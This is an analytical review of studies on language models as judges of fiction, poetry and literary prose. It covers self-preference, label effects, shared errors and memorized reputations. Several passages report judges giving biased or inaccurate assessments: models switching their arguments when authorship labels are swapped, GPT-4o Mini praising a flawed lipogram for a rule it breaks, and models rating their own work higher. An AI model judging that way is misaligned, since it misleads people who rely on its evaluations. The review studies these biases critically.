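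Length mattered most to the human raters, although they had been told not to focus on it, and the network features came next. GPT-3.5's ratings of human stories depended on much the same features, but its ratings of its own stories depended more on joy, anger and other emotions. Sonnet's ratings of both sets depended on a mixture of emotion and network features. The researchers find it striking that GPT-3.5 seemed to use different criteria for its own stories, since it wasn't told who had written them.

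The evidence for different criteria is weak. XGBoost predicted GPT-3.5's ratings of its own stories correctly 75% of the time, but GPT-3.5 gave those stories a 4 about 74% of the time, so always guessing 4 would have done almost as well. SHAP explains XGBoost's predictions, and XGBoost had learned very little about the ratings.

The 99.6% accuracy for Sonnet's ratings of its own stories is misleading for a different reason. The data contained each story four times, with nearly the same rating each time. If copies of a story were in both the data used to build the trees and the data used to test them, the program could have memorized the stories. Logistic regression, a simpler method that can't memorize as easily, reached 85.7%, the same as always guessing "high". The features do help predict human ratings, for which logistic regression was right 49% of the time, compared with about 36% for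 always guessing the most common class.

Haim and colleagues conclude that both models are biased toward their own stories. Their design cannot separate self-preference from a preference for machine text, because neither model rated the other's stories. No people rated the machine stories, as the researchers acknowledge, so those stories may have deserved their scores. Readers in the previous study disagreed about whether very similar stories deserved high scores.

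Length may explain GPT-3.5's scores, since its stories averaged 121 words and the human ones averaged 71. But it doesn't explain Sonnet's, since Sonnet's stories averaged only 54 words and still outscored the human ones.

### Judging an idea without its details

Length and detail are hard to remove from a story without ruining it, but easier to remove from answers to the *Alternate Uses Task*, a standard creativity test that asks for unusual uses of a common object. In *The Effect of Idea Elaboration on the Automatic Assessment of Idea Originality*, Domanti, Agnoli and colleagues (2026) studied 4,813 uses for a shoe or a fork. ChatGPT-4o produced 3,548 of them in 81 separate chats, and 81 psychology students produced the rest. Two trained students rated all the answers for originality without knowing who wrote them.

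ChatGPT-4o also rated the answers, as did two programs trained on human ratings of earlier answers. These were OCSAI, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3, and CLAUS, which is based on XLM-RoBERTa, a language model unrelated to ChatGPT. The researchers then cut each answer to its core idea and had the three automatic scorers rate it again. They took this method from an earlier study, in which an answer explaining how to fill a shoe with sand, pebbles and a toothpick rake was cut to "Portable Zen Garden".

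The researchers used each scorer's own ratings to divide the human participants into a more creative half and a less creative half. Each cell in the table shows the average score for full answers, followed by the average for core ideas.

| Scorer | ChatGPT-4o's answers | More creative people | Less creative people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained human raters | 1.99 (full answers only) | 2.11 (full answers only) | 1.96 (full answers only) |
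| OCSAI | 2.87, then 2.77 | 2.70, then 2.80 | 2.62, then 2.46 |
| CLAUS | 3.31, then 3.02 | 3.09, then 3.10 | 2.96, then 2.95 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 3.49, then 2.06 | 3.07, then 2.78 | 2.37, then 2.04 |

All three automatic scorers rated ChatGPT-4o's full answers above those of both groups of people. When Domanti and colleagues removed the detail and left only the core ideas, all three rated the more creative group of people highest, though for OCSAI the difference was too small to rule out chance.

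That overstates the result, because a group chosen for its high scores will do well. Averaging the two human halves gives a rough but fairer comparison. By that measure, ChatGPT-4o's preference for its own answers did reverse, from a lead of about 0.8 points to a deficit of about 0.35. CLAUS's preference disappeared, but OCSAI's shrank only from about 0.2 points to 0.14. Detail therefore explains all of the preference shown by ChatGPT-4o and CLAUS, and about a third of OCSAI's.

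The study also includes a comparison that Haim and colleagues lacked, because CLAUS rated answers by a model unrelated to it. CLAUS favored the machine answers by a smaller margin than ChatGPT-4o did, but its scores also varied much less. Relative to that spread, the two margins were about equal. ChatGPT-4o's apparent self-preference may therefore be just a general preference for detailed answers.

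It is unclear whether people share that taste, because the human raters never scored the core ideas. They also gave about 94% of the full answers a 2, which leaves little room for a preference to appear. The result may not apply to stories either, since what counts as padding in a list of uses for a fork may be the substance of a story.

### Film plots and five judges

A complete test of self-preference has every judge rate every author's work, including its own. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, collected such data for product descriptions, scientific abstracts and film plots, which are the closest of the three to fiction. The researchers took 250 plot summaries from Wikipedia and had GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1, Mixtral and Qwen2.5 write new summaries of the same films from only the title and year. Each model then saw pairs of human and machine summaries of the same film,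 with every pair shown in both orders, and chose which film to recommend for purchase.

Human readers made the same choice blind for the summaries by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They chose GPT-4's summaries over the human ones 58% of the time, while the models did so 70% of the time. People chose GPT-3.5's summaries 57% of the time and the models 56%, so the models showed no extra preference for them. The evidence for bias was much stronger for product descriptions, where people chose GPT-4's text 36% of the time and the models 89%. The human figures for each kind of text come from only six research assistants, and Laurito and colleagues call them preliminary.

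The order in which texts are shown may hide some of the models' preference for machine-written text. GPT-4 chose whichever film came first 73% of the time. Showing each pair in both orders keeps this bias from favoring either author, but it also pulls the results toward 50%. In the researchers' example, a model automatically picks the first text in 80% of cases and prefers the machine text in 90% of the rest. Overall, it would choose the machine text only 58% of the time.

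Żatuchin (2026, *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*) used the same data to look for self-preference. On average, the models chose a machine-written film summary over the human one 67.4% of the time when they had written it themselves and 62.0% when another model had. This difference of 5.4 percentage points can't come from some models writing better summaries or some judges favoring machine text in general, because every model appears equally often as author and as judge on both sides of the comparison.

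The difference could be due to chance. Żatuchin tried all 120 ways of pairing the five judges with the five authors, as if each judge were rating its own work, and eight of them gave a difference at least as large as the actual one. Across all three kinds of text, the difference was 1.9 points, which is also compatible with chance. Żatuchin concludes that the models share a taste for machine text, with no detectable preference for their own. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and discloses that the question bears on its business.

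This result does not rule out self-preference for film plots, because the film data would have had only a 42% chance of revealing a true difference of five points. Some choices also varied between runs, with GPT-3.5 choosing GPT-4's film summaries over the human ones 54%, 66% and 70% of the time in three runs and failing to make a clear choice in up to 142 of 500 trials. Żatuchin calculates that adding models would help more than repeating the test with the same five. With ten models and 200 trials per pairing, a study of one kind of text would have about a 92% chance of detecting a five-point difference.

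## Six models grading one another's Tang poems

Laurito and colleagues had five models judge one another's film summaries and their own. *Capabilities and Evaluation Biases of Large Language Models in Classical Chinese Poetry* (Ma, Yao and Haensch, 2025) used the same design on a larger scale. Six models wrote about 15,000 poems in the Tang style, and every model graded every poem.

The six were DeepSeek-V2-Lite, Qwen2.5, GLM-4, Mistral, Baichuan2 and Gemma 2, all small models that anyone can download. Each wrote about 2,500 poems, one for every combination of four forms, five poets to imitate, five themes, five emotions and five images. One request was for a seven-character quatrain about farewell in the style of Du Fu, conveying sadness and mentioning willows.

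Tang forms fix the number of lines (four in a quatrain, eight in regulated verse) and the number of characters in each line, usually five or seven. Certain lines must rhyme, and syllables from two classes of tone must alternate in set patterns.

The judges gave each poem a whole number from 1 to 5 for prosody, theme, emotion, imagery and structure, and classical language. Their instructions named the Tang poet but not the model that wrote the poem, and didn't mention that the poem was an imitation, so a judge could have mistaken a poem by Gemma for one by Du Fu. This could have raised the scores of all six models, but it probably matters less for comparing them with one another.

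### Self-preference or leniency?

Ma and colleagues compared each model's average score for its own poems with the average score the other models gave them. Baichuan, GLM and Mistral scored their own poems higher than the other models did, which at first sight looks like self-preference. DeepSeek, Gemma and Qwen scored theirs lower.

But Baichuan, GLM and Mistral, the three models that seem to favor their own poems, also gave higher scores to the other models' poems. The three that seem to underrate their own were stricter overall. Differences in leniency alone could produce this pattern.

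Comparing the scores each judge gives its own poems with those it gives other models' poems corrects for how lenient the judge is, but not for differences in skill between the models. The researchers report these figures for four judges.

| Judge | Average score for other models | Score for itself | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 4.64 | 4.72 | +0.08 |
| GLM | 4.60 | 4.73 | +0.13 |
| Baichuan | 4.50 | 4.63 | +0.13 |
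| Qwen | 3.86 | 4.06 | +0.20 |

The paper prints Baichuan's difference as −0.13 and describes the model as modest, but 4.63 is more than 4.50.

When each judge's leniency is removed from the scores, all four models rate their own poems above the others'. The gap is largest for Qwen, which had seemed to give its own poems modest ratings before the adjustment. Its high self-rating may be deserved, since the human scholars also rated its poems highest. GLM's poems also got fairly high scores from the other judges.

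The scores Mistral and Baichuan gave themselves are harder to explain by skill. The other judges gave their poems the lowest scores of the six, but both models rated their own poems above average, and Mistral ranked its own second. This is the study's best evidence of self-preference, though the differences are small. The models may not have recognized their own poems, since a judge that favors the kind of verse it tends to write would produce the same result. Measuring the effect properly would require all 36 averages and a method like that of Awuni and colleagues, which adjusts for judge leniency and author strength together.

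The scores don't simply follow variety of vocabulary either. The other judges gave low scores to both Baichuan, which had the least varied vocabulary of the six, and Mistral, which had one of the most varied.

### An error the judges shared

Qwen, DeepSeek and Gemma received the highest scores from other models. Two scholars of classical Chinese poetry graded 50 anonymous poems by each model on the same five dimensions. The model judges had rated the three nearly equal, but the scholars gave Qwen an average of 4.53, Gemma 3.76 and DeepSeek 3.72.

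Prosody accounts for most of the 0.77-point difference between Qwen's and Gemma's overall scores. The scholars gave Qwen 4.46 for prosody and Gemma only 1.72, which explains about 0.55 points of the difference if the overall score is a simple average of the five dimensions. Gemma did well on theme, with 4.56.

Some of Gemma's mistakes were obvious. It often wrote seven-character quatrains regardless of the requested form. Asked for regulated verse, with eight lines of five characters, it once wrote four lines of seven. In another poem, it ended a line about old dreams drifting away like smoke with the English word "blown". The judges were told the requested form, so they could have caught the errors of form by counting lines and characters, which a program can do reliably. For lyrics in strict Song-dynasty forms, *PoeTone* (Qu, Yuan and Färber) uses a formal score for structure, tone and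 rhyme alongside model judges and human ratings.

The judges' scores were most consistent with one another on prosody. Ma and colleagues took this as a sign that the models had learned reliable criteria for form, but the scholars' scores suggest that the judges were missing the same faults.

Agreement among judges is good evidence only when they make their mistakes independently. Suppose each of six judges misses a broken tone pattern 40% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all six will miss it about 0.4% of the time. But if they all learned from texts that rarely explain tone patterns, they may all miss it together 40% of the time, in which case approval from all six is no better evidence than approval from one.

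Partly shared errors also weaken a panel. When n judges' errors have an average correlation of r with one another, their average score is about as precise as that of

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

independent judges. With six judges and a correlation of 0.8, that is only 1.2 judges. Adding more judges of the same kind would never raise it above 1.25.

Ma and colleagues call the result an "echo chamber" and attribute it to overlapping training data. Some of their evidence is weak. They plot each judge's average scores for the six authors as a line, and treat non-parallel lines as a sign of shared bias. But judges with the same standards and different leniency would produce parallel lines. Non-parallel lines mean that the judges disagree about how far apart the authors are, or that the lenient judges can't score the better authors much higher because the scale stops at 5.

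The researchers also report that poems by different models have a semantic similarity above 0.94, where 1 means identical. But the models responded to the same requests, and the program that measured similarity had learned mostly from prose, so it may treat any two Tang-style poems as nearly alike. The researchers also found that all six models' poems lacked the traditional association between willows and sad partings, which exists because the Chinese word for "willow" sounds like the word for "stay". However, the program could have failed to detect this association.

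The scholars' scores have limits too. Only one scholar rated each poem, so their agreement can't be measured. One was a lead author of the study and the other was a collaborator on the project. An English word in a Chinese line might also have revealed to them which model wrote the poem. These problems matter most for judgments of imagery or emotion, and less for features anyone can check, such as the number of lines.

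The correlations between the scholars' scores and the judges' average scores are less informative than they seem. Across all 150 poems, the correlation was 0.31 for theme and 0.20 for prosody. Among Gemma's poems alone, it was 0.62 for theme and −0.18 for prosody, which the researchers find striking. But with only 50 poems, −0.18 could be chance, and the average prosody score of 1.72 suggests that most of Gemma's poems scored too low to differ much.

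The study included no human poems, so it cannot show a preference for machine text. It also provides little evidence of how much the judges overrate machine poems in general. The scholars' scores for the three leading models averaged 4.00, while Qwen's scores averaged 3.86, though Qwen graded all six models. The clearest error is specific to form, and larger or newer models might not make it.

### Seven judges and 200 Persian texts

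Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *CLIN*, collected 100 short Persian literary texts by people and 100 by GPT-3.5. The texts, many only a sentence long, were about hope, despair, longing, love and friendship. Five graduate students, all native Persian speakers, rated each text from 1 to 3 on six qualities, as did seven models, including GPT-5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The table shows the correlation between the judges' scores and the students' average ratings. Each figure is an average over the seven judges.

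| Quality | Human texts | GPT-3.5 texts |
|---|---|---|
| Originality | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Fluency | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Elaboration | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Emotion | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Creativity | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| Attractiveness | 0.07 | 0.07 |

The judges ranked the two sets about equally well on originality, fluency and elaboration, but did worse at ranking the GPT-3.5 texts on creativity and emotion. Even the largest difference, 0.14 for creativity, could be due to chance, because each set has only 100 texts and the seven judges may have erred on the same texts. The GPT-3.5 texts may also have differed less from one another in creativity, which would make them harder to rank.

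These correlations cannot show favoritism. If a judge added half a point to every GPT-3.5 text, its ranking of those texts would stay the same, and so would the correlation. Comparing the judges' average scores for each set with the students' averages would test for a preference for machine text. It could also test for same-family preference, since two of the judges, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, have the same developer as GPT-3.5.

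The study is more informative about shared errors, because the researchers also combined judges by majority vote. Single judges' originality scores had an average correlation of about 0.40 with the students'. By a rough calculation that allows for noise in the students' ratings, averaging three such judges' scores should raise this to about 0.5 if their errors are independent. A majority vote among Claude, Gemini and GPT-5 reached 0.41, and one among three weaker models reached 0.36. When the stronger three were shown one another's scores and could revise their own, the correlation was 0.42.

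Shared errors would explain why combining judges helped so little. A majority vote on a three-point scale also discards some information, and a gap of 0.1 is not conclusive with 200 texts. The wording of the questions may be one source of shared error, since every judge answered the same questions. When Modarres and colleagues paraphrased the questions, Claude's new fluency scores correlated at only 0.33 with its old ones.

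A simple count of the different content words in a text predicted the students' elaboration ratings of the human texts significantly better than Claude did.

### A judge that preferred human poems

In *POEMetric*, Li, Wang and Wilkinson (2026) tested a model judge on human and machine poems. They took 203 English poems in fixed forms, mostly ballads and sonnets, from the websites of the Poetry Foundation and the Academy of American Poets. Thirty models then wrote a poem to match the form and theme of each one. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded all the poems from 1 to 5 without being told who wrote them.

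Gemini gave the human poems an average of 4.22 for overall quality, compared with 3.20 for DeepSeek-R1, the best model, and 3.11 for its own poems. Seven experts, including poets and literary scholars, graded a sample of 58 poems and also preferred the human ones. They rated the human poems about 1.3 points above the average for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini, Gemma 3 and GPT-4o. Gemini's margin over the same five models was 1.2 points. Lay readers might have disagreed. *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (2025) reviews earlier experiments in which some lay readers rated machine poems higher for beauty and rhythm.

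Gemini's preference for human poems may depend partly on memory. It recognized 80 of the 203, either by reciting the poem or by identifying the poet's style, so its judging was not fully blind, and a poem's reputation could have raised its score. The experts recognized only one of the 13 human poems they read and still preferred the human work, which suggests that the human poems were in fact better. Gemini's average score for the 123 poems it didn't recognize would show how much recognition raised its scores.

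*Can Large Language Models Outperform Non-Experts in Poetry Evaluation?* (Sawicki, Grzes and colleagues, 2025) tested Claude 3 Opus on 90 poems and judged each poem's quality by the standing of the place where it appeared. Claude ranked small batches of poems against one another, and its rankings correlated with that measure at 0.87, compared with 0.38 for the best result from non-expert readers. Memory could have helped here too, because Claude may have seen some of the poems in training, along with where they were published.

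The choice of judge probably mattered as well. Li and colleagues chose Gemini over DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o partly because it matched the experts' scores more often, 66% of the time. They then report the same 66% as validation of Gemini's results, but it isn't independent evidence because they had already used it to choose the judge.

DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o also gave all the authors similar scores. The standard deviation of their overall quality scores was about 0.2, compared with 0.63 for Gemini. Gemini's figure matches the standard deviation of its average scores for the human poets and seven leading models. If the researchers calculated the other two figures the same way, neither judge could have scored the human poets more than about 0.6 points above the average model, while Gemini scored them 1.4 points above it. With DeepSeek-R1 or GPT-4o as the judge, the study would have found a much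 smaller preference for human poems, or possibly none.

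## What changes when the judge is told who wrote the text

Gemini recognized many of the human poems in POEMetric without being told who wrote them. Knowing the author can itself change a judgment. The *label effect* is the change caused by stating an author, true or false, while the text stays the same. In most experiments with model judges, labels make the judge less favorable to machine-written text, whereas the Llama judge favored machine-written stories when it scored them blind.

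### One bus ride in thirty styles

In *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) measured the label effect using Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 French book that tells one trivial story in 99 ways, including as a sonnet, a dream and science fiction. In the story, a young man quarrels with another passenger on a crowded bus, and the narrator later sees him with a friend who is telling him to add a button to his overcoat.

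The researchers took 30 of these exercises in Barbara Wright's English translation. For each one, they gave GPT-4 Queneau's plain opening version of the story and a one-line instruction naming the style. Judges then saw Queneau's exercise and GPT-4's side by side and chose the one that better matched the style. The 556 human judges compared five pairs each, and the 13 language-model judges, which did not include GPT-4, compared all 30 pairs three times.

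A third of the human judges saw no authors' names. Another third saw true labels, "Human-written, by Queneau (transl. Wright)" and "AI-generated, written by GPT-4". The rest saw the labels swapped, with GPT-4's text under Queneau's name. The models judged under all three conditions. The table shows how often judges chose the machine text, including in later variations of the experiment.

| Judges and labels | No labels | True labels | Swapped labels | Label effect (points) |
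|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, original labels | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% | 13.7 |
| Models, original labels | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% | 34.3 |
| Models, "AI-authored" and "Human-authored" | 49.7% | 39.6% | 62.7% | 23.1 |
| Models, "award-winning AI" and "a human" | 49.5% | 41.0% | 60.6% | 19.6 |
| 14 models judging texts by 14 models | 54.5% | 39.9% | 65.7% | 25.8 |

The label effect is the rate under swapped labels minus the rate under true labels. For people this is 61.5 − 47.8 = 13.7 points, and for models it is 64.1 − 29.8 = 34.3. Swapping changes both labels, so the effect combines any advantage of the human label with any handicap of the machine label. Adding half the effect to 50 gives the average rate at which judges chose the text labeled as human, about 57% for people and 67% for models.

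Compared with the blind condition, true labels lowered the models' rate of choosing GPT-4 by 19.6 points, and swapped labels raised it by 14.7. For people, the changes were 7.5 and 6.2 points.

All 13 models had a larger label effect than people did on average, but Queneau's fame accounts for part of the models' response. The original labels contrasted a celebrated author with a piece of software, and "written" with "generated". With the plain labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", the models' label effect fell by a third, from 34 points to 23. Haverals and Martin call the two results comparable, but only the direction is the same, not the size. They didn't repeat the test with people, so their finding that models are 2.5 times as susceptible as people applies only to the original wording.

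### Praise and blame for the same words

Style matching is partly a matter of taste, so a judge could defend either choice in most pairs. The lipogram, which bans the letter "e", is an exception because Wright's translation obeys the rule and GPT-4's version breaks it nine times. Models chose GPT-4's version 28.9% of the time under true labels and 63.9% of the time when it had the human label. People chose it less often when it had the human label (18.2%, down from 38.7% under true labels), though only about 30 people judged this pair in each condition. One of the models, GPT-4o Mini, defended the faulty version by praising it for leaving out the letter.

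The Cockney exercise produced one of the largest swings. Wright spells out the accent so thickly that readers have to sound out the words, while GPT-4 mostly adds slang such as "geezer". Models chose GPT-4's version 23.1% of the time when the labels were true and 89.7% when they were swapped. One model that saw the true labels said Wright's spelling showed deep commitment to the accent, while another that saw the swapped labels called it nearly incomprehensible.

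The researchers measured how common such reversals are in the larger experiment in the last row of the table, where each judge gave a reason for every choice. They compared 5,846 pairs of judgments in which the same model judged the same two texts, once with true labels and once with swapped labels. The model changed its choice in 32.5% of these pairs.

The overall rate rose by about 26 points while 32.5% of choices changed, so about 29% of choices must have moved toward the text with the human label and only 3% away from it. Some of those changes could be noise, but noise should move choices in both directions about equally, so it is unlikely to explain the imbalance. In the other two-thirds of cases, the choice stayed the same.

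When a model discussed vocabulary or dialect spelling under both sets of labels, its argument changed sides 31% of the time, compared with 9% for arguments about clarity. A reader can usually tell whether a passage is hard to follow, but it is easier to argue either way about whether an odd spelling is authentic. The models wrote these reasons after choosing, so the reasons may justify the choices without having caused them.

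### Why the models didn't prefer GPT-4 when blind

In the main experiment's blind condition, the models chose GPT-4's text 49.4% of the time, and people chose it 55.3% of the time. The models slightly undervalued machine writing relative to human readers, so model judges do not always prefer machine text.

Although the judges' average was near 50%, their rate of choosing GPT-4 ranged from 0% for one style to 95% for another, so they weren't choosing at random. They mostly agreed with readers about which styles GPT-4 had done well in. Across the 30 styles, the models' blind choices had a correlation of about 0.8 with people's, calculated from the published rates.

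The task probably explains much of this. The judges had to decide which text fit a named style, not which was better, and a fluent, tidy text often fits badly. In the exercise called "Hesitation", Queneau's narrator speaks in halting fragments averaging about six words, while GPT-4's speaks in complete, confident sentences. One person in 30 chose GPT-4's version, and no model ever did. GPT-4 did best on "Logical analysis", where it produced something like a psychologist's report with headings. A judge asked only to pick the "better" story, with no named style to check, can more easily reward polish.

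Queneau's skill is a weaker explanation. A master should be harder to beat than a Reddit user, which might explain why neither people nor models strongly favored GPT-4's versions. But most of the people who read the exercises blind still chose GPT-4's, and Queneau's skill can't easily explain why the models favored them less than people did.

The models may also have known the book. It is famous, and the prompt described the reference story as Raymond Queneau's even in the blind condition. A model that had seen Wright's translation in training could have recognized the original, in which case the comparison would not have been blind. Suppose this happened in a third of cases, and in those cases the models chose GPT-4 29.8% of the time, as they did with true labels. To reach 49.4% overall, they would have had to choose GPT-4 about 59% of the time in the remaining cases. Recognition could therefore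 hide a preference for machine text.

Of the human judges, 8% had read the book and another 23% had heard of it. Those who had never heard of it chose GPT-4 57.7% of the time when they weren't told who wrote the texts, slightly more often than the whole group. Their label effect was almost the same as the whole group's, at 13.4 points. The researchers could not separate the models by familiarity with the book. Testing them on new exercises by a living writer, which no model could have seen in training, would settle whether familiarity affected their choices.

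GPT-4 was also an old model to use as a writer by the time of the experiments, in the spring of 2025. The larger experiment used 14 models as both writers and judges, including Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek R1. Each wrote all 30 exercises, and each judged all 420 texts against Queneau's. When the judges weren't told who wrote the texts, the rate at which they chose the machine versions rose to 54.5%, a small but statistically clear preference. Better writing could explain the rise, but no people read the new texts, so it is impossible to say whether the models now overvalued them.

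### Did the models choose their own texts?

The larger experiment could have tested for self-preference, because every model judged every model's work. The appendix gives the label effect for each of the 196 combinations of judge and writer, from −6.7 to +70.0 points, but those figures compare true labels with swapped ones. The researchers report the blind choices only as an average over all the combinations, so readers can't tell whether a model chose its own texts more often than other judges chose them.

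The complete model responses are public, so one could test for self-preference with the method of Awuni and colleagues, which holds the author fixed and changes the judge. But there are only 420 blind comparisons of a judge's own text with Queneau's, 30 for each judge. Even the average over all 14 judges would have a standard error of up to about 2.4 percentage points, so a small self-preference would be hard to tell from chance.

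*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a judge is told that a text is its own. Ten models each picked 20 items, 30 times over, from a list of 200 one-sentence story requirements describing events, characters, settings and styles. The same models then scored the resulting sets from 1 to 7 on qualities such as originality and coherence. Every model chose from the same ready-made sentences, so no judge could favor its own phrasing.

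For the label test, the researchers paired one of a judge's own sets with another model's set that the judge had scored about equally when blind. The judge then scored each set twice, once described as "your own selection" and once as the work of "another language model". Sets averaged about 4.9 with the "own" label and about 4.5 with the "other" label, regardless of which model had made them. All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label. Compared with the blind scores, the "own" label raised scores and the "other" label lowered them.

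Both labels name a machine author, so a machine label doesn't always lower scores. The effect can also depend on which machine is named. Chae and colleagues describe an earlier experiment on blog posts in which the name "Claude" raised judges' scores and "Gemini" lowered them. Their own result concerns lists of requirements and may not carry over to finished stories, where a judge has much more to go on than the label. If it does carry over, a model that grades a draft in the conversation where it wrote it may be lenient simply because it can see that the draft is its own.

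### Three Italian stories under three labels

Queneau's judges always compared two texts, so a gain for one was a loss for the other. *Machines Prefer Humans as Literary Authors* (Rospocher, Salgaro and Rebora, 2026) had models score one story at a time. ChatGPT wrote three children's stories in Italian in the style of Roald Dahl. GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 then filled in a questionnaire about each story, with instructions that attributed it to a human, an AI or both together. Each model answered 100 times for each combination of story and label, for a total of 3,600 questionnaires. These are some of the average scores.

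| Question | Human label | Human and AI label | AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beautiful (1 to 7) | 5.34 | 5.25 | 4.92 |
| Exciting (1 to 7) | 3.21 | 3.14 | 2.55 |
| Could win a literary prize (1 to 5) | 3.09 | 2.71 | 2.35 |
| Should be taught in schools (1 to 5) | 4.21 | 3.90 | 3.64 |

The human label produced higher scores than the AI label on all four questions. The largest difference relative to the length of the scale was for the literary prize, at 0.74 points out of a possible 4. But this question is partly a forecast, and a judge that lowers its estimate for an AI author could be right, because prize juries may well turn down a story they know a machine wrote. The "beautiful" question is a better test because the words are the same whoever wrote them. The difference on that question was only 0.42 points out of a possible 6.

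The labels had less effect on the judges' answers to questions about content. The judges found violence 33.0% of the time when the text was labeled as human and 30.7% of the time when it was labeled as AI. Their answers about discrimination and mockery of characters' bodies also changed little. This fits the results for Queneau, where judgments of clarity changed less than judgments of authentic style.

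Every version carried a label, so the experiment can't show whether the human label raised scores or the AI label lowered them. The number of questionnaires also makes the results look firmer than they are. All 3,600 answers come from four models reading three stories, and more answers about those stories wouldn't show how a model would treat a different one. Rospocher and colleagues acknowledge the narrow choice of stories and the dependence between answers, and note that many of the differences for the ChatGPT judge were not statistically significant. The models preferred stories labeled as human-written, but despite the paper's title, no human wrote any of them.

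### Reading the story or remembering its reputation

A famous title can also reveal who wrote a story. In *SAGE*, Wang and Zhou (2026) had GPT-5-mini score 100 short stories from 1 to 5 on twelve qualities, covering the treatment of culture, emotion and philosophical questions. Fifty were classics by authors such as Chekhov, Kafka and Woolf, 30 were pulp stories, and 20 were by open models, including versions of Llama and Mistral. The classics averaged 4.02, the pulp stories 3.85 and the machine stories 2.83.

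The model scored each story in two ways. In one, it saw only the text and was told to ignore anything it knew about the work. In the other, it saw only the title and author and had to estimate the scores from what critics and scholars had written. The overall averages were almost the same, at 3.74 for the text and 3.72 for the title and author.

Wang and Zhou offer two explanations for this. The judge may have found the same qualities in the text that critics have found, or it may have recognized famous stories from their style and drawn on their reputation even when the title was missing. They think both are probably true, and regard the match as a strength because it suggests the method would also work on new stories with no critical reputation.

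That conclusion doesn't follow, because the match is between two averages over all 100 stories. Suppose the judge scored every classic 0.3 points higher when given only the title, and every other story 0.3 points lower. Since half the stories are classics, the overall average would stay the same. The published averages for classics, pulp and machine stories combine the two methods, so they can't rule this out. Comparing the two scores for each story would show how closely they agree.

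The title-only scores are especially hard to interpret for the machine stories. Nobody has written criticism of a story from a research dataset, so a judge asked for the scholarly consensus on one has to guess. Wang and Zhou don't explain what the author line contained for these stories. If it named a language model, the judge was responding only to that label and a title.

Reputation may well affect the judge's scores for the classics. A model trained on thousands of essays about *The Metamorphosis* can recognize Kafka's story without the title. One test would be to change the names and settings in well-known stories, or to put a famous author's name on an obscure one. If the judge were rating only the text, its scores would hardly change.

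The ranking may also be correct. The machine stories came from small open models, and the researchers deliberately included some with low ratings in the original dataset, so it would be surprising if they were as good as Chekhov's. But no human experts scored the stories for this study, and the reported agreement of more than 94% is between two evaluations by the same model. The paper first says the second evaluator had no access to the first one's output, but according to the appendix, it received all five rounds of that output before scoring the stories. This agreement therefore can't show that either set of scores is right.

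### How one judge can lean both ways

A blind judge has only the text to go on, so if it rewards detail and smooth sentences, it will favor machine stories that have more of them. Telling the judge who wrote each story may shift its preference the other way. Haverals and Martin suggest that models have learned from text in which mentions of AI writing often come with criticism, and that training on human preferences has taught them to defer to people. They tested neither explanation. Comparing models before and after preference training, with the same texts and labels, would help check them.

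A rough calculation shows how the two tendencies combine. In the main Queneau experiment, true labels lowered the odds of choosing GPT-4's text from 0.98 (49.4 to 50.6) to 0.42 (29.8 to 70.2), multiplying them by about 0.43. A hypothetical judge that chooses machine stories over human ones 60% of the time when it isn't told who wrote them has odds of 1.5. If labels have the same effect on this judge, it would choose the machine story only 39% of the time with true labels (odds of 0.65) and 73% of the time with swapped labels, so the labels would determine whether it appears to favor machines or people.

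With the plain labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", the odds of choosing the machine story fall by less, and this judge would choose it almost exactly 50% of the time. The judge would look unbiased only because the label hid its preference for polished prose. When it compares two machine stories, both carry the same label, so it will still prefer the smoother one.

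## Do machine stories earn their higher marks from human readers?

If model judges favor machine stories because the stories are better, readers who don't know who wrote them should favor them too. Lay readers did favor the machine's five-sentence stories, but experts did not. A larger experiment with literary prose found a similar split, as well as a way to make experts prefer the machine's writing.

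### Trained writers against three chatbots

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked 28 writers, nearly all from American graduate programs in creative writing, to imitate acclaimed authors in passages of up to 450 words. The 50 authors included Han Kang, Annie Ernaux and Salman Rushdie. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro got the same instructions, which described the content of each passage in detail. In a second round, the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT (trained it further) on the complete works of each of 30 authors.

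Readers saw one human and one machine passage side by side, without names, and chose which was better written and which was closer to the author's style. The readers were the 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated people from an online panel.

| Readers | Machine author | Quality, odds ratio | Quality, chose machine | Style, odds ratio | Style, chose machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
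| Trained writers | Prompted chatbots | 0.13 | 27% | 0.16 | 29% |
| General readers | Prompted chatbots | 1.82 | 57% | 1.06 | 51% |
| Trained writers | Fine-tuned ChatGPT | 1.87 | 58% | 8.16 | 74% |
| General readers | Fine-tuned ChatGPT | 5.42 | 70% | 16.65 | 80% |

The odds ratios look more dramatic than the choices behind them. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so a 75% chance means odds of 3 to 1. The researchers divide the odds of choosing the machine passage by the odds of choosing the human one. But choosing one passage means rejecting the other. If p is the probability of choosing the machine passage, the ratio is therefore the plain odds squared:

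$$\text{odds ratio} = \frac{p/(1-p)}{(1-p)/p} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^2$$

For trained writers judging quality, 0.13 is the square of the plain odds, 0.36 to 1. They favored the human passage by about 2.8 to 1 and chose the machine passage about 27% of the time. For general readers, 1.82 means plain odds of 1.35 to 1 in favor of the machine passage, which they chose about 57% of the time. The percentages the researchers published for fine-tuned ChatGPT fit this formula, because a 70% chance has odds of 2.33 to 1, and 2.33 squared is 5.4. The researchers describe the trained writers' choices as a "six- to eight-fold" preference for human work, but that is true only of the squared odds.

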